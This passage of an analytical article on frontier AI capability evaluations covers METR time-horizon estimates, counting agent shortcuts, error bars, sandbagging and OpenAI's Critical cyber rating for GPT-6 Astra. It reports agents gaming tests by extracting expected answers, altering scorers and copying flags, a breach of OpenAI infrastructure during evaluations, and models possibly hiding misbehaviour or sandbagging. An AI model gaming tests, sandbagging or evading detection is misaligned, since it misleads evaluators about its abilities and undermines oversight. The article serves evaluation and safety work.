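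METR's actual calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate less volatile than this. But if an agent passes nearly all the long tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond them, at a point that depends on how quickly success declines on the shorter ones. The 270-hour figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. Dropping the cheating runs causes a similar problem, because it removes the data that would show where Sol starts to fail. This is presumably why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours.

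Such an extrapolation also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's method treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption in an analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A single straight line through both regions can have the wrong slope for long tasks, and that error matters more the further the estimate lies beyond the longest task.

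The human times are uncertain too, since METR had few successful attempts on some tasks and none on others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3. For Sol, the treatment of cheating matters about ten times as much as even that error. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend across many models can be fairly reliable even when the estimate for one model is not.

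As models improve, the shortage of tasks shifts to longer ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's suite then had just 14 tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. This should reduce the need to extrapolate, but it doesn't settle how to count shortcuts. A model that cheats on a 200-hour task could distort the estimate as badly as Sol did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, say that capabilities are improving rapidly but "getting harder to measure".

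### Whether a shortcut shows a dangerous ability

The shortcuts discussed so far only hid what the agent could do, but some also demonstrate an ability. The clearest examples are in ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues left some captured flags out of the success counts because the agent hadn't used the intended flaw.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | By another route |
|---|---|---|---|
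| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks on intended exploits but by only 16 on flags. GLM-5.1 leads Opus 4.7 on flags but trails it on intended exploits.

Wang and colleagues read transcripts to find out what the other routes were. Most often, the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. More rarely, it decided the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for a completely different way in by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail). These agents found a flaw nobody had pointed them to and turned it into a working attack, which is arguably harder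 than the assigned task.

Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability, but they still use the stricter count as their main measure. Judging every agent on the same flaw makes comparisons between models fairer. It also helps a defender who wants to know how serious a particular flaw is.

When an evaluator is deciding whether a model is dangerous, the flag count is closer to the right measure, since an attacker who wants to get into a system rarely cares which flaw the model uses. The count may be somewhat too high, because it includes runs that the judge rejected for reproducing a known public exploit, which a person could have found without the model's help.

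The flag count also comes from runs with standard defences switched off. With the defences on, GPT-5.5's intended exploits fell from 120 to 21. Wang and colleagues did not report the same test for the 90 flags the model captured by other routes, so it is unknown how many of those attacks would work on a well-protected machine.

At the other extreme, copying a flag from a website would not help an agent break into a server whose secrets nobody has published.

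Attacks on the test itself are harder to classify. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to a report that OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached during ExploitGym evaluations on 19 July 2026. Like the Hugging Face break-in, this breach deserves no credit on the assigned task, but the evaluator should report it as evidence of hacking ability.

Shortcuts also provide evidence about what a model tends to do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning, if those models had learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected shortcuts would bring the pass rates under different scoring rules closer together, but the evaluator would still have to rule out that the model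 had become better at hiding them.

### Asking whether the route exists outside the test

The evaluator can separate these cases by asking whether the same route would exist in the real setting of concern, and whether it would lead to the same harm. For an evaluation of whether a model can break into servers, the answers might look like this:

| What the agent did | Would it work in a real attack? | How to count it |
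|---|---|---|
| Exploited a different flaw in the target | Yes, if real targets have similar flaws | Success at breaking in, failure on the named flaw |
| Ran published attack code | Yes, on unpatched systems, but the attacker could find the code alone | Separately, as an attack the model did not devise |
| Copied the flag from a website | No | Ability unknown; repair and rerun |
| Altered the scoring program | No, since a real target has no scorer | Ability unknown; repair and rerun, and report any hacking skill it took |
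| Flooded the server until it stopped | Only if the attacker wants an outage, which simple tools can already cause | Failure at breaking in |

How to score such a run depends on the harm the test is meant to measure. Sol extracted source code containing the expected answer, which it couldn't do in AI research, where nobody has the answer yet, so the run isn't evidence either way about whether Sol could automate research. But skill at getting hidden files out of a protected system could be relevant in a cyber evaluation.

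A shortcut can also be available in the real world without producing the outcome that matters. On *Incident-Arena*, some agents restored a broken system temporarily instead of making a lasting repair. Engineers can do the same with a real system, but it will fail again. An evaluator testing whether a model could run computer systems unsupervised should count such a run as a failure.

One objection is that the evaluator can't foresee every real setting, and a resourceful agent will find routes there that nobody anticipated. This is a good reason to give credit for unplanned attacks on the target. It is a much weaker reason to give credit for attacks on the scorer or for copied answers, since those routes exist only because someone built a test.

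Depending on the question, the range can also narrow without any new runs. In the example of 100 runs, suppose that 4 of the 15 shortcut passes exploited a different flaw in the server and the other 11 copied the flag. The 4 are real break-ins, so the range for the model's rate of breaking in shrinks from 40–55% to 44–55%. The range for exploiting the named flaw stays at 40–55%, since an agent that used an easier flaw might have managed the named one too.

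An evaluator should therefore publish both the strict count and the count that includes shortcuts, along with the number of shortcuts of each kind. In this example, the report would list 40 clean passes, 4 break-ins through another flaw, 11 copied flags and 45 failures. Readers concerned with a different harm can then recalculate the rate. If the evaluator also gives a figure with the shortcut runs dropped, it should state which tasks lost most or all of their data. When the strict count falls below a capability threshold and the other count above it, the developer should not rely on the strict count until the evaluator has repaired and rerun the affected tasks.

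## Setting error bars for a deployment decision

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has audited a test of 60 hacking tasks, and the developer wants to know whether the model is below a capability threshold. The agent attempted each task five times and passed 114 of the 300 runs, or 38%. The developer had decided in advance that a score of 50% would suggest the model had reached the threshold. Whether the 12-point gap is wide enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold depends on how much the score could vary by chance and on the size of the errors that the audit found but couldn't remove.

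### Counting tasks instead of runs

The simplest calculation treats the 300 runs as independent. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the test, is then:

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 300) = 2.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That is about 5.5 points, so the interval runs from 32.5% to 43.5%.

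But the runs are not independent. An agent that can attack a particular server will probably pass that task most of the time, and one that can't will fail every time. Five runs of one task therefore provide less information than one run of each of five tasks. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. To allow for them, the evaluator calculates a pass rate for each task and treats the 60 rates as the data. If their standard deviation is 0.40, the standard error is:

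0.40 / √60 = 5.2 percentage points

The margin almost doubles, to about 10 points, and the interval becomes 28% to 48%. The 300 runs give the same precision as about 88 independent ones.

Even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would reduce the margin only from 10.1 to 9.5 points, because most of the variation is between tasks. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to about 7. The 10.1-point margin is the right one if the 60 tasks represent the many systems an attacker might target. If the developer cared only about these 60 tasks, the margin would be 3.5 points.

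Tasks can form clusters too. If the evaluator had built the 60 tasks from six old flaws, with ten variations of each, the proper unit of analysis would be the flaw. Six flaws are too few for a precise estimate.

METR reports that much of the uncertainty in its time horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which it estimates by redrawing the task set at random many times and recalculating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR gives every model much the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all the estimates together, and comparisons between models are more precise than their separate intervals imply. If a second model took the invented test and the task-by-task differences between the two models' pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin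 on the overall difference would be about 5 points.

### Errors that go only one way

After allowing for chance, the upper limit is 48%, just below the threshold. But the audit left some runs in doubt:

| Remaining problem | Runs | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by a known shortcut | 12 | 4 points too high |
| Passes by shortcuts that reviewers probably missed | 6 | 2 points too high |
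| Refusals | 18 | 6 points too low |
| Runs that used up their token budget | 24 | 8 points too low |

Subtracting 6 points from the lower limit and adding 14 to the upper limit gives a range of 22% to 62%, so the evaluator can no longer rule out that the true score reaches the threshold.

Letting these errors cancel would be a mistake. The resulting net correction of 8 points (14 minus 6), which gives a score of 46%, assumes that every effect is at its maximum. Evaluators also cannot infer from a shortcut in one run what the agent would have done in another run that it refused.

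Another common method is to square the errors, add them and take the square root. Here that gives √(10² + 6² + 8²), or about 14 points, and an upper limit of 52%. The method is meant for independent errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Refusals scored as failures can only lower it, so their average effect isn't zero, and more data won't remove that effect. With 600 tasks, the sampling margin would fall to about 3 points, but the full range would still be 29% to 55%.

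Adding all the worst cases can be too cautious, however. The true rate would be 62% only if chance had lowered the score by 10 points and the agent could have passed every refused or unfinished run. A less cautious calculation assumes that the effects are independent and that each is equally likely to have any value from zero to its maximum. The corrected score is then 42%, with a 95% range of 30% to 54%. The chance that the true rate is at or above the threshold is about 9%, compared with 1% if the evaluator considers only sampling error.

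The 9% depends on its assumptions, and the errors may share a cause. For instance, a clumsy scaffold can waste tokens on every task and provoke refusals. Assuming the worst case is safer when the evaluator has no evidence about the size of an effect, but if a small experiment can measure it, the evaluator should use the measurement. For example, if a helpful-only version of the model attempts the 18 refused runs and passes five, the likely correction for refusals is about 2 points instead of anything up to 6.

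Some errors will escape the audit. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task suites, that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite overly strict scoring on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, that caused a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If an undiscovered bug had lowered the invented score by a similar proportion, the true figure would be about 45% before any other correction. An evaluator with a record of past errors like these can use it to decide how much to allow for those not yet found.

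### When every run fails

If no run passes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain. A better method is to find the highest true success rate, p, at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing this limit below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the limit well for all but the smallest samples.

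Repeated attempts at the same task are clustered, so they can't be counted as independent runs. If an agent fails all five attempts at each of 60 tasks, the safe upper limit on its success rate is about 5%, based on 60 tasks, not the 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. All five attempts at each project failed, three of them by an earlier version of the model. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on that project. They are even weaker evidence about other long projects, because METR tried only two. METR used these results to check its main estimate and did not base its conclusion on them.

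Evaluators who record how far a model gets in failed attempts may notice improvement before the first success. In one stargazing attempt, for example, the model got notably further than GPT-5 had.

### Reached, not reached or not ruled out

An evaluator can conclude that a model has reached a threshold only if the lower limit of the error bar is above it, and that the model hasn't only if the upper limit is below it. A range of 22% to 62% supports neither conclusion, so the evaluator cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

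| Claim | Errors that could make it false | Most useful further work |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the threshold | Leaked answers, shortcuts, lax scorers, accidental extra access | Read every pass; try new tasks; correct the environment and rerun |
| The model has not reached it | Refusals, small budgets, missing tools, strict scorers, sandbagging | Use a helpful-only version; raise the budget; train on the task |

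An error can therefore weaken one claim and strengthen the other. The extra access in AISI's Zero Energy test weakened the evidence from Astra's successes, but it would have made an agent's failure more convincing.

The evaluator should report the chance of undetected sandbagging separately from the error bars, because sandbagging doesn't lower a score by a fixed number of points. If there is a 2% chance that a model is hiding its ability undetected, its true success rate in that case could be almost anywhere above its score. OpenAI's framework calls for testing that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it weren't sandbagging.

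A score is also only indirect evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold, since the threshold usually describes something the model can do in the world. With refusals counted as successes, Astra exceeded three of the indicative thresholds on OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge but still missed the fourth. A confidence interval can't settle how to interpret this mixed result. Sometimes the evaluator can instead test the capability directly by having the model do the dangerous task under controlled conditions.

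### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

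On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule this out, but it acted on that finding by extending its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation.

By 1 September, OpenAI had evidence that Astra had reached the threshold. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when a hardened browser opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several previously unknown flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Refusals and small budgets give no reason to doubt successes like these. It is still unclear how much the experts' guidance contributed and whether success on a few targets shows that the model could succeed on many.

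An outside test by Irregular is relevant to the second doubt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine, though the browser's sandbox was switched off. It solved none of the challenges labelled Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

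The two findings are compatible, because Astra's failures in one test don't disprove its successes in another. Irregular doesn't state how long Astra had for each challenge, and OpenAI's experts waited 29 hours for Astra's first escape from a browser. Irregular's difficulty labels are also predictions, and not very accurate ones, since Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and only 30% of the Medium ones. Still, Irregular's result is a reason to doubt the word "many". OpenAI demonstrated the ability on a few hardened systems and inferred that it extends further. That inference is reasonable when the alternative is releasing the model with weaker safeguards, but it is a poor basis for telling defenders exactly which systems are at risk.

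OpenAI's response was narrower than a reader of its framework might expect. The 2025 text requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether the new controls met the required standard. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

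### METR's bound six months ahead

A finding that a model is below a threshold also goes out of date. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to work out how long such a finding would hold. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without people. Both could arise inside a company before any release, so METR estimated the most capable model that OpenAI might develop over the next six months.

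The calculation had three steps:

1. METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a time horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
2. It assumed that OpenAI had had a similar model internally 60 days earlier, and projected each sample's growth forward from that date.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

This produced an upper limit of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR rounded that up generously to 20 hours, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

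METR then argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail too often to be dangerous in either way. Such a model would fail half of 20-hour tasks, and the longest tasks it could complete 80% of the time would take about five hours. METR also thought a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation, because in some areas, checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write it. Agents had also so far done worse in messy real settings than on METR's tasks.

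METR also checked for errors that would push the estimate in one direction. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible shortcuts, and people confirmed 14. METR counted those 14 as failures, which lowered the horizon estimate by about an hour. It also found seven faulty tasks. Counting the shortcuts as successes and dropping the faulty tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even this result far from concerning.

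However, the six-month projection started from the lower estimate. Its limit of 13 hours 25 minutes is 2.3 times the upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes that METR had measured in November. Multiplying 17.4 hours by the same factor gives about 40 hours, twice METR's bound. This rough figure is probably too high, because METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous cheating and looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, which biases the correction for those tasks upwards. Still, the calculation shows that the 20-hour bound depended on METR's judgment about shortcuts as well as on the growth trend.

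The bound also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no exceptional increase in computing power. METR relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the model's abilities or withheld any technique known to improve performance drastically.

Later results don't clearly show whether the forecast held. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was within the bound, but its two other ways of counting Sol's shortcuts gave estimates far above it. Counting shortcuts differently had changed the November estimate by only an hour.

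### What rules and company policies require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable after applying a safety margin.

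The margin must account for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, improvements after the test and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could satisfy the wording with either the cautious range of 22% to 62% or the milder one of 30% to 54%, as long as it justified the choice.

The Code requires evaluators to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers could, and to have enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. METR had about half that for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, receiving an early version on 4 November 2025 and sending OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected its results, so it had to collect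 new ones. An evaluation done this quickly needs a wider margin.

Qualified outsiders must normally test the model too. If the developer can't find any, it must treat their absence as another source of uncertainty. The Code allows less testing for a model no more capable than an earlier, safe one, provided its scores are no higher "within a negligible margin of error". Sixty tasks would rarely be enough to show this, since even the paired comparison in the invented case has a margin of 5 points.

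Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Company policies leave more to judgment. OpenAI's framework requires evaluators to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and to train it further if the company plans to release the weights. OpenAI then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. The framework sets no minimum sample size or confidence level.

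Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes sections on published Risk Reports and external review. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and criticises Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on. Flexibility makes sense when results are ambiguous, but it makes written reasoning more important because readers can no longer check a decision against a fixed rule.

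The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 (September 2025) of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework alongside the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI and the EU Code.

GovAI reports that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for two US state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers also arrange outside testing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site, under rules covering conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can check whether a company's protections work, but someone still has to check the capability scores that determine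 which protections it needs.

### Whether company reports explain their conclusions

Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies published scores without explaining why those scores meant a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was below the High threshold and didn't explain why. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't say what they meant or which ones decided the outcome.

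Stein-Perlman also gave examples of how much the testing method could change a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Meta's tests greatly understated its model's hacking ability, and other researchers raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%.

One reader replied that high thresholds could be reasonable because test scores exaggerate how useful models are in practice. METR makes a similar argument about its own tasks and gives examples, so readers can judge it. Stein-Perlman complained that the companies had not done this.

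OpenAI's reports on Astra are better in several ways. For the laboratory tests, OpenAI published the indicative thresholds and counted refusals in two ways. It stated which definition of Critical it applied and described the demonstrations that had persuaded it. Irregular reported both the average success rate on its long hacking tasks and the number of tasks Astra solved at least once, which deals with the problem of multiple attempts.

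The step from evidence to decision is still hard to check. OpenAI's announcement of the Critical rating doesn't state how likely the rating is to be right, or what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Irregular's assessment gives neither confidence intervals nor the budget for each challenge. These gaps matter less for Astra, because a working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence by itself. They would matter much more if a company claimed that its model was safe, because that claim depends on the upper limit. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to what Stein-Perlman asked for. It gives a bound, explains why a model below the bound would be safe, and lists ways the conclusion could be wrong.

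### What a wide margin costs

Developers could avoid nearly every dangerous release by always assuming the upper limit, but they would also delay many harmless models. A simple rule compares the two costs. If p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, stronger safeguards are worth applying when:

p × expected harm without them > (1 − p) × cost of applying them needlessly

In the invented case, p is about 9% with the one-sided errors included, so safeguards are worthwhile if the expected harm is more than about ten times their cost. With sampling error alone, p would be 1%, and the expected harm would have to be more than about a hundred times the cost. Leaving out refusals and budgets can reverse the decision.

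The expected harm from releasing a model depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely someone is to misuse the model, and how much the safeguards would help. Holding the model back can delay research and prevent defensive work, as Astra's case showed. These quantities are hard to estimate, but a developer that releases a model has implicitly judged them.

The developer has options between full release and none. When the evaluator can't rule out a threshold, measures that are easy to apply and reverse, such as closer monitoring, restricted access and further tests, are usually justified. More burdensome measures can wait for stronger evidence. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern, tightening security as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. At launch, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders afterwards.

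A margin can also be so wide that no model could ever pass. If every result is "not ruled out", the finding no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, and staff may start to ignore it. Narrowing the error is better than ignoring part of it. A developer that must plan for the upper limit also has a reason to pay for good elicitation, because a convincing test could spare it unnecessary safeguards. A developer that may rely on the raw score benefits from careless testing, since refusals and small budgets make the model look safer.

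Competition adds pressure to accept smaller margins. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It may do this only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. To use this exception responsibly, OpenAI would need reliable estimates of how dangerous both models are, and it would probably have less access to the rival's.

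### What the report should disclose

A reader should be able to recalculate the range and see which assumption would change the decision. For the invented test, the report would include at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Threshold of 50% not ruled out; an upper limit below 50% would have ruled it out |
| Model and conditions | Exact version, test dates, safeguards, scaffold, tools and token budget |
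| Raw results | 114 passes in 300 runs, with the pass rate for each of the 60 tasks |
| Sampling error | 28% to 48%, with tasks as the unit |
| Inflating errors | 12 known shortcut passes; about 6 missed ones, and how the evaluator estimated them |
| Deflating errors | 18 refusals and 24 runs out of budget, all scored as failures |
| Combined range | 22% to 62% from the worst cases; 30% to 54% under the milder assumptions |
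| Sandbagging | Which checks the evaluator ran and what share of known sandbaggers they caught |
| Independence | Who ran the test, who paid for it and who could change or block the report |
| Expiry | Which changes, such as further training or a better scaffold, require a new test |

The report should also include some transcripts. The EU Code requires developers to give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, plus any runs that strongly influenced the conclusion. Random selection prevents developers from choosing flattering samples, but five samples will rarely reveal an uncommon shortcut.

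Published scores need a record of corrections as well. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The same kind of mistake in a cyber evaluation could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Evaluators will have to withhold some details, such as unpatched flaws and instructions for making weapons. They can still say what they left out, how it affected the conclusion and who else has checked it. METR did part of this by disclosing that confidential information from OpenAI supported its 20-hour bound. Readers can't verify that information, but they know which part of the argument they are taking on trust.
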